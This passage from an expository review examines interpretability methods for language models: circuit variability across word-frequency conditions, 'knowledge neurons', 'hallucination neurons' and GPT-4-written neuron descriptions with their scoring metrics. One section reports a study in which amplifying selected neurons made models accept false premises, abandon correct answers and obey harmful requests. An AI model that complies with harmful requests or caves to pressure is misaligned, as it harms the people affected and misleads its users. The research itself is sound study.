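Circuits can differ even when the model is computing the same thing. Makou and colleagues tested this by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distractors, and the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a control condition that mixed the bands, with three separate samples for each condition. Across five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this produced 75 circuits.

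ACDC found the circuits by testing connections between components one at a time. It replaces the signal on a connection with the signal from a prompt with the repetition removed, and deletes the connection if the model's output barely changes. The circuits captured most of the models' ability. Removing the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to 0.44 per cent in the other six.

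In Pythia-1.4b, most of the difference between circuits from different frequency bands came from repeating the extraction. Circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.366, which means that two circuits of equal size would share about 54 per cent of their connections. Circuits from two samples of the same band had a similarity of only 0.385, or about 56 per cent shared. A researcher with one circuit per band could easily mistake this variation for a difference in how the model handles rare and common words.

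To test whether the remaining difference affected function, Makou and colleagues took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the condition the added connections came from and by 0.733 on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 0.010. Across the five models, the gain on the other conditions was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the original one. In models above 70 million parameters, connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the accuracy gap between the common connections alone and the full circuit.

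They also swapped the models' internal states between prompts from different bands, without using the extracted circuits. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped state at least 94 per cent of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

To check that the method could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy from the prompt, and after another, it had to use a memorised table. Separate ablations confirmed that six models used different components for the two rules. In those models, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. Circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.211, compared with 0.789 for circuits extracted repeatedly for the same rule.

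However, the circuits for rare and common words are not perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from the two higher-frequency bands reached 71.7 per cent accuracy on lower-frequency words, while those from the two lower bands scored 79.9 and 85.9 per cent on their own words. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the low-frequency circuits being larger. They also found that accuracy was slightly higher, by 0.016 to 0.029, when connections were tested on their own condition. They attribute this difference to the ablation method because it disappeared when they replaced signals with zeros.

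That argument is weak for the larger models, because zeros reduced their accuracy almost to nothing, leaving little room for a difference. With average values instead of zeros, the advantage in the three largest models was 0.048 to 0.069. This was larger than before but not statistically significant, so a small amount of specialisation remains possible. In a smaller repeat of the study on subject–verb agreement, the benefit on other conditions was 94 to 99 per cent.

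A component missing from one extracted circuit may appear in the next, so its absence is poor evidence that it lacks the labelled function. The heads with recognised roles were more stable than the connections. In Pythia-1.4b, 25 heads attended to the answer as an induction head should, and all of them were in the core common to every condition.

### How often the role labels repeat

Makou and colleagues also labelled every head by its attention in the copying task, as a previous-token head, an induction head, a head that mostly attends to the start of the text, or a head with diffuse attention. When they repeated the procedure with new words but the same model and task, 13 to 23 per cent of the labels changed. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7 to 35 per cent of labels.

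The agreement looks better than it is, because most heads fall into two common classes. In Pythia-1.4b, 67.2 per cent of heads attend mostly to the start of the text and 26.6 per cent have diffuse attention. Two unrelated sets of labels with the same mix of roles would agree on about 52 per cent of heads in that model and about 31 per cent in Pythia-70m. Overall agreement can also be high even when agreement is poor on the rare roles, which are usually the ones researchers want to find.

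The number of heads labelled as induction heads can depend heavily on how the label is defined. Makou and colleagues' score measures attention to the previous occurrence of the current word, not to the word after it. Doan and colleagues' study has the same ambiguity. Makou and colleagues acknowledge this and report that switching to the standard position leaves 86.9 per cent of all role labels unchanged. Yet only about 27 of the 1,088 heads in the five models have the induction label under their score, while 100 pass the same threshold at the standard position. The second count is more lenient because it doesn't require the pattern to dominate the head's other attention. Even so, anyone who reuses a published list of induction heads needs to check which position the score measured.

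## Neurons labelled as storing facts or causing hallucinations

Much of the search for a model's stored information has focused on the neurons in its feed-forward blocks. A "knowledge neuron" supposedly stores a particular fact, and a "hallucination neuron" supposedly makes the model state falsehoods. The scores used to assign these labels predict something about a model's answers, but the evidence that they measure storage or a cause of hallucination is much weaker.

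### How a neuron gets credit for a fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks in sentences. Given "The capital of Ireland is __", BERT assigns a probability to "Dublin". Dai and colleagues scored each of its 36,864 neurons by its contribution to that probability:

attribution = w̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and P(w) is the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter fixes the activation at w. The gradient P′ is the rate at which that probability changes with the activation. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the gradients along the way. A single gradient at the normal value could understate the neuron's effect, because a neuron that had already pushed the probability close to 1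 would have almost no gradient there. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps.

Since the formula varies only one neuron, the integral simplifies to P(w̄) − P(0). If the probability of "Dublin" is 0.60 normally and 0.45 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.15. The score therefore measures how much one neuron raises the probability of one word, and only the choice of prompts connects the score to a fact.

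A neuron could also score highly because of a prompt's grammar or wording. To remove such neurons, Dai and colleagues used several paraphrases of each fact. For each paraphrase they kept the neurons that scored above 20 per cent of the highest score, then discarded any that recurred in too few paraphrases. They first set the minimum at 70 per cent of the paraphrases and adjusted it until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The final average of 4.13 therefore largely reflects these settings and doesn't show that BERT stores each fact in about four neurons.

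Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 29.03 per cent, which would take a probability of 0.50 to about 0.35. Doubling their activations raised it by 31.17 per cent. Neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect in either test. The first result adds little to the score, which already measures the effect of setting each neuron to zero. The second is more independent because doubling takes the activations beyond the range in the formula.

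Dai and colleagues also found that two facts involving different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared only 0.09 knowledge neurons on average. A fact's knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on web texts that mentioned both parts of the fact, with the answer blanked out, and 0.019 on texts that mentioned only the subject, with a random word blanked out. But the two sets of texts differ in the missing word as well as in whether they state the fact. A neuron that responds whenever BERT is about to predict a city could produce this difference without storing anything about Ireland.

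### The same search finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammatical agreement. They had BERT choose between words such as "that" and "those" before "horses". For plurals, the search found the same neuron in every combination of a noun with "these" or "those". For singulars, it found another neuron in 93 per cent of combinations with "this" and 75 per cent with "that". By the search's own measures, these grammatical patterns were about as localised as facts, and the neurons were in the same upper layers.

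The result shows a weakness in the paraphrase filter, which keeps neurons that matter for anything the prompts have in common. Niu and colleagues' prompts shared a grammatical number, so the filter kept neurons for number. Paraphrases about Ireland's capital share both a fact and the answer "Dublin", so the filter can't separate neurons for the fact from neurons for the answer. A discriminant test would use prompts with the same answer but a different fact, such as "James Joyce was born in __".

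Even if grammar counts as knowledge, the plural neuron did not follow the grammatical rule exactly. Suppressing it also made "scattered" less likely, apparently because "scattered" usually comes before plural nouns, although "scattered rioting" is correct English. Suppressing the neuron changed BERT's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2 per cent of cases. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold "token expression patterns", meaning tendencies for certain words to appear together, and that the rest of the model still determines the final prediction. They did not show that the same neurons handle both facts and grammar.

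A small replication casts doubt on whether the neurons are specific to individual facts. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the attribution method to one layer of a model, using 20 prompts. On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-scoring neurons for a prompt belonged to the same group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons each appeared for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the answers included "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". *Darkness Visible* argues that these neurons route information instead of storing it.

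Zeroing the top 20 neurons in that study raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points. This is surprising, because a positive score means that zeroing the neuron alone should lower the probability. Either the neurons' effects do not simply add up, or the ranking included neurons with large negative scores. Either way, an engineer cannot predict from the neurons' high ranks what removing them as a set will do.

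### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers often defend a claim about where a fact is stored by editing the model at that location. Dai and colleagues tried to replace facts by changing the labelled neurons' output weights. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none when they edited the same number of random neurons. This shows that the labelled neurons are better targets than random ones, but not that the fact was stored there, since an edit elsewhere might have worked as well.

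Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, used causal tracing to test whether locating a fact in particular whole layers helps to choose which layers to edit. In causal tracing, the experimenter adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer predicts the right answer, then restores the normal output of a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the fact.

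Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at several layers with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one feed-forward block. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried erasing and strengthening facts, with ROME and with other editing methods, and the tracing results explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variance.

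These experiments undermine the argument that successfully editing a fact confirms where the fact is stored, though they did not test Dai and colleagues' neuron scores. Hase and colleagues suggest that later layers can override information from earlier ones, and vice versa, so a model may express a new fact even if the layers that carried the old one are unchanged.

Defenders of the label can also use the distinction between locating a fact and editing it. If these are separate problems, a neuron can be a good place to intervene even when nobody knows how the model stores the fact. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* takes roughly this view of knowledge neurons and ROME, rating their evidence from intervention as strong but their account of the mechanism as weak. Messick's principle that validity depends on use also supports this defence, since someone correcting an outdated fact mainly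 needs the correction to work.

The defence then depends on how well the edits work. Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset. ROME is more reliable on the edited sentence, but the change often does not hold when the fact is worded differently. After GPT-2 XL was edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada, it still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada".

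To say that private or dangerous information has been erased is a stronger claim, because the model must not produce it even when the prompt is reworded. When Dai and colleagues erased 20 neurons linked to places of birth, BERT's perplexity on those facts rose from 1,450 to 2,996, so it gave the correct answers much lower probability. Its perplexity on other relations rose by only 1.1 per cent. This is good evidence that the effect was selective, but it doesn't establish that the model no longer contains the birthplaces.

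### Selecting hallucination neurons

Dai and colleagues started with a fact and looked for neurons that supported it. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead compared a model's right and wrong answers. They asked each model each trivia question ten times, then kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly. They excluded questions that the model declined to answer.

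For each neuron, they measured the size of the vector it contributed at a token, divided by the size of the whole feed-forward block's output. They averaged this ratio separately over the words that gave the answer and over the rest of the response. They then trained a classifier to pick out the answer words of false responses from everything else. A penalty on the total size of the classifier's weights pushed most of them to exactly zero. The neurons that kept positive weights, between about 0.001 and 0.035 per cent of each model's total, became the "H-Neurons". (The paper's printed equation reverses the labels for right and wrong answers, so anyone following it literally would select the opposite neurons.)

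Gao and colleagues tested the classifiers on new questions, with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The table shows accuracy for three of their six models, with the result for an equal number of random neurons in parentheses.

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
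| Mistral-7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |

The biomedical results show that the signal extends beyond trivia. The high scores on questions about invented things are harder to interpret. The correct response to a question about an invented medicine is that it does not exist, so a classifier could succeed by telling confident answers from refusals. This may be why even random neurons reached 80.9 per cent in Mistral-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the labelled neurons did worse than guessing.

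### Detection in new domains

Three studies in 2026 tested these neurons further. They mostly report AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. A detector no better than chance scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers in six domains, using five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 in the domain used for training but 0.563 in the others. Classifiers trained on general trivia scored 0.861 on trivia and between 0.510 and 0.634 elsewhere. Vaddi and Vaddi counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including mistakes about the sentiment of financial news or the safety of code. Their results show that one classifier does not detect every kind of error, but doing so is a broader requirement than detecting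 invented facts.

Some classifiers scored far below 0.5 in a new domain. One trained on code and tested on moral judgements scored 0.210. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the same neurons have opposite roles in the two domains. A simpler possibility is that the classifier learned which answer the model tends to give. If a model answers "yes" too often in one task and "no" too often in another, a classifier that learned to associate "yes" with error in the first task will score below 0.5 in the second.

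In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested four models on medical questions. Detectors using 500 random neurons from one layer did almost as well as the best detectors, and selecting neurons rather than choosing them at random helped mainly when a detector used fewer than about 50. They conclude that many neurons carry the signal.

The main figures combine four datasets with very different error rates, which explains part of this result. PMC-LLaMA, for example, got 75 per cent of medical exam questions wrong but only 7 per cent of a set of automatically generated questions about research papers. A detector could therefore score well just by recognising the type of question. The last column below gives the AUROC, calculated from the published error counts, of a detector that uses only the question's source dataset.

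| Model | Best detector | 500 random neurons | Dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.719 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.770 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.758 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.667 |

In PMC-LLaMA, the detector does barely better than a guess based only on which dataset a question came from. Detectors trained and tested on a single set of exam questions scored only 0.600 and 0.586 in that model. The evidence of a real signal is better in Llama-3.1-8B, where single-dataset detectors scored between 0.785 and 0.974.

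*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the selection in Gemma 3 4B with some changes. Detection worked on trivia (0.811) and biomedical questions (0.974), but less well on questions typed into a search engine (0.628). The evidence for the labels on individual neurons was much weaker. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets, 19 had activity that correlated above 0.7 with that of at least one unselected neuron. When neurons are this similar, the penalty tends to keep one and discard the others almost arbitrarily.

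Repeating the selection on resampled data gave lists with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.45 to 0.69, so two lists of equal size would share about 62 to 82 per cent of their neurons. No neuron was on the lists for all three datasets. Yet the classifier trained on trivia scored 0.868 on biomedical questions, so a detector can work in a new domain even when repeating the selection there would pick mostly different neurons.

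### Changing the neurons' activity

If these neurons cause hallucinations, suppressing them should make a model more accurate. Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors from 0 to 3, but measured what they call over-compliance rather than accuracy. As the factor rose, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, abandon correct answers when challenged and obey harmful requests. The trend was uneven, and in Gemma-3-4B the tendency to give in to challenges rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues used random neurons as a baseline for detection but describe no such control for these experiments. Strongly amplifying any neurons might weaken a model's ability to refuse or object.

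The later studies measured accuracy and found little effect. When Vaddi and Vaddi set the labelled neurons to zero in three models, the error rate changed by a statistically insignificant 0.19 percentage points. In Vankadaru and colleagues' experiments, steering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for the selected neurons, although some included fewer than 50 hallucinated answers and could have missed a real effect.

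Cavus and colleagues did find a significant effect, but it was the opposite of what the label implies. Suppressing the neurons labelled as causing hallucinations in Gemma 3 4B lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, while suppressing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent. They interpret this as confirming that the labelled neurons have a causal role. It may confirm some role in answering questions, but switching off neurons that cause false answers should not make a model less accurate.

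This result does not clearly refute Gao and colleagues either, because the two studies selected neurons differently. Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, which could include neurons that were more active on correct answers, while Gao and colleagues kept only those with positive weights. Gao and colleagues also chose the penalty strength partly to preserve accuracy on trivia when they suppressed the neurons, so their selection favoured sets of neurons that could be suppressed with little loss of accuracy.

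### Over-compliance, uncertainty or hallucination

Gao and colleagues argue that the neurons reflect a general tendency to satisfy the user, and that hallucination is one result of it. If so, "hallucination neuron" is the wrong name, because an over-compliance score should be high when a model obeys a harmful request with accurate instructions, and could be low when it makes a mistake for some other reason. The scaling experiments favour this interpretation, though the missing control makes their evidence less certain. The selection procedure doesn't directly support it, because neither group of responses included refusals.

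Another plausible explanation is that the neurons respond to unfamiliarity or low confidence, since questions that a model always gets wrong probably involve less familiar names than those it always gets right. Vankadaru and colleagues compared their detectors with a simple measure of confidence, based on the probability the model gave to its own output. The confidence measure scored 0.764 and the neurons 0.863 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.736 and 0.808 in BioMistral. Confidence therefore captures much of the signal but not all, although the mixture of datasets may have affected both measures.

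A better test would compare right and wrong answers from the same dataset for which the model was equally confident. If the neurons still distinguished them, uncertainty alone could not explain the score. The test should also include honest refusals, which Cavus and colleagues counted as incorrect answers when they trained their classifier. A monitor trained with those labels could report a hallucination when the model correctly says it doesn't know.

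## Neurons described by a language model

The searches for knowledge and hallucination neurons began with a function and looked for neurons that matched it. Another approach has a language model describe what each neuron in a network responds to. This can label hundreds of thousands of neurons, and each description comes with a score. The score separates real descriptions from mismatched ones, but it often fails to detect descriptions that are too broad.

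### Explain, simulate and score

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to all 307,200 feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model. They ran GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of short excerpts and found those in which a neuron was most active. GPT-4 read a few of these, with the activation next to each token, and wrote a short description, such as "words for kitchen tools". GPT-4 then acted as a simulator. Given only the description and some new excerpts, it predicted how active the neuron would be at each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations over all the tokens.

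Neurons are inactive on most text, so a random excerpt may contain nothing to predict. The usual version of the score therefore used ten excerpts, five containing the neuron's top activations and five drawn at random.

Few descriptions scored well. OpenAI's public summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports more than 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, about 0.3 per cent of the total, and says that most of them are not very interesting. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that the top 1,000 scored between 0.83 and 0.98 and came mostly from the first few of the model's 48 layers. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that scores were lower in deeper layers and in larger models.

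In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) recomputed the scores of 400 neurons and found an average correlation of 0.160. At that correlation, the predictions account for less than 3 per cent of the variance in a neuron's activations. Chen also tried a rule that ignores the description. It predicts activity at every token of the neuron's five top-activating excerpts, which OpenAI's files list first, and none elsewhere. The rule scored 0.227 and scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

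GPT-4 did not see the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used this rule. The result does show that a simulator could outscore GPT-4 by recognising the right excerpts, without knowing which words in them activate the neuron. Chen separates the two abilities with an identity:

score = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within excerpts and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' average activations. The share of the variance between excerpts is η² for the real activations and η̂² for the predicted ones. For GPT-4, r_w averaged 0.143, η 0.288 and η̂ 0.296, so the first term is about 0.13. This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages taken over different neurons, but it suggests that most of GPT-4's small score came from predicting the right tokens.

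### How a broad description scores well

Precision and recall measure two different ways in which a description can be wrong. Precision is the share of the inputs fitting the description on which the neuron is active. Recall is the share of the inputs activating the neuron that fit the description. (Some studies swap the two names, because they treat the neuron as a detector of the concept and not the description as a prediction about the neuron.)

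Suppose a neuron responds almost only to stringed instruments, but a model describes it as responding to "musical instruments". The table gives invented results for 10,000 sentences.

| | Neuron active | Neuron inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence mentions a musical instrument | 95 | 405 | 500 |
| Sentence mentions none | 5 | 9,495 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Recall is 95 per cent, because 95 of the 100 activating sentences fit the description. Precision is only 19 per cent, because the neuron does not activate on 405 of the 500 sentences that mention an instrument. Predictions of activation based on the description would therefore be wrong about four times out of five.

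A test with five activating sentences and five random ones would usually miss this. The test would detect it only if at least one random sentence mentioned a trumpet or a piano, and there is an 81 per cent chance that none would. If the activating sentences are drawn at random from the 100, the description gets a perfect score in about 63 per cent of such tests. Over all 10,000 sentences, the correlation between the description and the neuron's activity is 0.42.

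The problem gets worse when someone optimises the score. Bills and colleagues also searched for combinations of neurons that were easier to describe, repeatedly adjusting each combination to raise its score. Atkinson and Feucht report that these combinations scored 0.718 on average in the layer they used, compared with 0.147 for single neurons. Some of this gain may be real, since a combination can avoid the polysemanticity of its individual neurons. But the search would also favour combinations whose descriptions are wrong in ways that ten excerpts don't reveal.

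### All and only the described inputs

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the highest-scoring of these descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They drew 300 neurons at random from about 1,700 whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, and interpreted each description as a claim that the neuron is active on every input the description covers and on no others.

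To test "all", they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each in a sentence. This avoids the problem of rare counterexamples. In the invented case, the neuron would be active on only about four of 20 sentences about instruments. To test "only", they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the description. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95 per cent valid.

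Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. For example, one neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The average F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with zero when Huang and colleagues paired descriptions with the wrong neurons. The descriptions therefore contain information about their neurons, but even the top 0.5% are unreliable.

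They counted a neuron as active at any activation above zero, but GPT-4 had written its descriptions from the strongest activations. Weak responses to unrelated words would lower recall even if the description covered every strong response. The low threshold would also raise precision, because a barely positive activation on "Thursday" would have counted as a success.

Among the 300 neurons, the original score and F1 had a correlation of −0.1. A strong correlation was unlikely because the original scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, but someone choosing among these neurons would still gain nothing by preferring those with higher scores.

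Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons causally carry the described concept. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They built tasks like this for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together appear in 27 per cent of the descriptions. They ranked the neurons by the scores of the relevant descriptions and replaced the activations of larger and larger fractions of them.

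On most tasks, replacing neurons chosen by their descriptions had about the same effect as replacing random ones. Neurons with descriptions about numbers did somewhat better than random. Choosing neurons by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words worked far better than either method, but that selection used the test inputs. No single neuron changed the answer in any task. On most tasks, an engineer who used the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit would therefore do about as well by choosing at random.

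Some descriptions are also too vague to test. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks, and more than 30 per cent of the descriptions contain "related to". Cronbach and Meehl had the same objection to "aggressiveness" as a construct. Huang and colleagues suggest writing descriptions in a programming language instead, though this would make them harder to read.

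### Two checks on the metrics

Researchers have proposed many other ways to score a description. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) puts 18 metrics and evaluation methods from 19 studies into one framework, called NeuronEval. Each method compares two lists of numbers. One contains the neuron's activation on each input, and the other records how much the described concept is present in that input, according to people, a labelled dataset or another model. The methods differ in where the second list comes from, which inputs they include and which formula they use to compare the lists.

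Many studies show human raters the inputs that most strongly activate a neuron and ask whether the description fits them. According to NeuronEval, this measures only recall. If a neuron responds only to cats and dogs, "animals" and "pets" both get perfect recall scores, even though they are too broad. Precision would give a perfect score to "dogs", which leaves out cats.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests. Both start with the correct concept for a neuron. The missing-labels test erases half of the concept's labels at random, which imitates a description that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds false labels to random inputs until the number of labels has doubled, which imitates a description that is too broad. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases. They required each metric, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, to drop by more than 0.001 on over 90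 per cent of neurons.

They ran the tests on neurons and other units from image and language models in eight settings, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. The table shows how often the score fell in the real models for some metrics. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of recall.

| Metric | Score fell, labels missing | Score fell, extra labels | Passed all tests |
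|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| AUROC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| Correlation, top-and-random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |

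Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. If a concept is present in one input out of 1,000 and a neuron matches it perfectly, doubling the number of inputs labelled as containing the concept adds one false label per 1,000 inputs. Accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.999, because the labels are still right for almost all the inputs without the concept, and AUROC falls to about 0.9995. F1 falls to 0.67 and correlation to 0.71. In the simulations, every metric except recall could detect extra labels when the neuron was active on at least 10 per cent of inputs, but many real neurons are active far less often.

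Bills and colleagues use correlation, which is a good formula, but it fails when half the sample comes from the most strongly activating inputs, because the other half, chosen at random, seldom includes any of the false labels.

In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known functions, such as the final neurons of an image classifier, each of which represents one category. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a description and measured how well each metric ranked the correct pairings above the incorrect ones, with 1 being perfect. Correlation over all inputs scored highest, at 0.877, followed by cosine similarity at 0.867 and AUPRC at 0.841. F1 scored 0.814, recall 0.672 and correlation on top-and-random inputs 0.661.

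They recommend the five metrics that passed both tests, though they warn that cosine similarity is sensitive to a neuron's average activation. Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement. Neurons inside a network may also behave differently from those in the final layer, which are trained to match a category.

Recall remains popular partly because measuring it takes little work, since raters need to see only the inputs that activate the neuron. Researchers can still oversample those inputs if they compensate by giving each one less weight in the calculation. *Beyond Top Activations*, a 2026 paper, uses a model to select the most informative inputs for human raters. Researchers can also combine two partial measurements, as Huang and colleagues did by measuring precision on generated sentences and recall on existing text.

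### Functions with known answers

Nobody knows the correct description of most neurons, or whether a short one exists. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using more than 2,000 artificial functions whose correct descriptions are known. Most of them transform numbers or strings of letters. Others imitate neurons, using the language model Vicuna-13B, instructed to rate how strongly a word relates to a hidden concept, such as road transport. The ratings averaged 0.85 for words that people had linked to the concept and 0.08 for unrelated words, so the imitation neurons mostly followed their instructions.

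FIND also includes complications that real components may have. Sixty functions respond to either of two unrelated concepts, as a polysemantic neuron does. Others follow a rule with an exception, such as giving a country's capital unless the country is in South America. FIND gives researchers the outside criterion that anxiety tests lack, although only for artificial cases.

Schwettmann and colleagues compared three ways for a language model to describe a function. In the first, the model saw the function's output for ten fixed words, two of them related to the concept. In the second, it acted as an agent and chose its own test words. In the third, it started with the fixed words and then chose more. A separate model read each description and tried to pick the matching word out of three, so guessing would score about 0.33. On the imitation neurons, GPT-4 scored 0.89 with fixed words, 0.56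 as an agent, and 0.89 with both. Without the fixed words, the agent tended to begin with common words such as "apple" and "dog", which gave no information about a function that responded only to arachnids.

The best agent failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. These results are for models from 2023, and newer ones would probably do better. The effect of the scoring method is less likely to be out of date. On the string functions, GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82 on the three-way choice, but its code reproduced the functions exactly in only 23 per cent of cases. Part of the gap arises because writing exact code is harder, and part because a vague description is often enough to pick the right answer from three.

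Success on FIND doesn't guarantee success on real neurons, because every FIND function has a correct description that someone wrote in advance. A method that fails on these functions is unlikely to be reliable on neurons that may have no such description.

### Later methods and simulators

Better prompts and stronger models have improved the original method only slightly. Lee and colleagues simplified the prompt by replacing the long list of activations with the plain text and the words that activated the neuron most. With GPT-3.5 writing the descriptions, the new prompt raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 writing them, the old and new prompts scored about the same, at 0.121 and 0.124.

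Human ratings of the descriptions were much more favourable. Five of the researchers rated descriptions of neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, without knowing which prompt had produced each description. GPT-4's descriptions from the original prompt averaged 4.37 out of 5. Descriptions written the same way for neurons from the same group had an average simulation score of only 0.23. The two scales are not directly comparable, but a description can evidently look convincing to people who study a neuron's activations and still be a poor basis for predicting them.

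The simulator also affects the score. Chen gave GPT-4's descriptions of the same 400 neurons to two newer simulators. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.125 and a commercial model, Jev, scored 0.197, compared with GPT-4's 0.160. The descriptions and excerpts were identical, so the differences come entirely from the method of measurement. When Chen shuffled the descriptions among the neurons, Jev's score dropped to 0.017, which is good evidence that its predictions depended on the descriptions.

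Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, list ten studies that used simulator correlation. They object that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at finding patterns more than the quality of the description. Most methods also still produce only one description per neuron. If a neuron responds to two unrelated things, that description will be too specific, however well the model writes it.

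Some newer methods test a description on text written for the purpose. In the test from *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a language model is told to write sentences that are literal examples of the description, which should strongly activate the neuron, and completely unrelated sentences, which should not. This can expose a description that is simply wrong. It is a weak test of whether the description is too broad or too narrow, because the model can choose the most obvious examples and the unrelated sentences include no near misses. A violin neuron described as "musical instruments" might pass if the model wrote mostly about violins.

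Natural language autoencoders apply a similar idea to a model's internal activations. One network turns an activation into text, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. The text could still be wrong about what the activation does. The simulation score has a related weakness, since it rewards any text that helps the simulator predict the neuron's activations. Bills and colleagues found that people also preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, which makes it less likely that the text worked as a code for the simulator.

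### What activates a neuron and what it does

Even a perfect account of when a neuron is active would not explain its effect on the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might make the next word more likely to start with a capital letter, or help the model count sentences. The description "full stops" would get the same score in both cases.

Oikarinen and colleagues treat the step from text to activation and the step from activation to output as two separate functions. An input-based description covers the first, and an output-based description covers the second. They consider both equally important and suggest that a neuron may need a different description for each. NeuronEval covers only input-based descriptions, and only three studies in Feldhus and Kopf's list used output-based tests.

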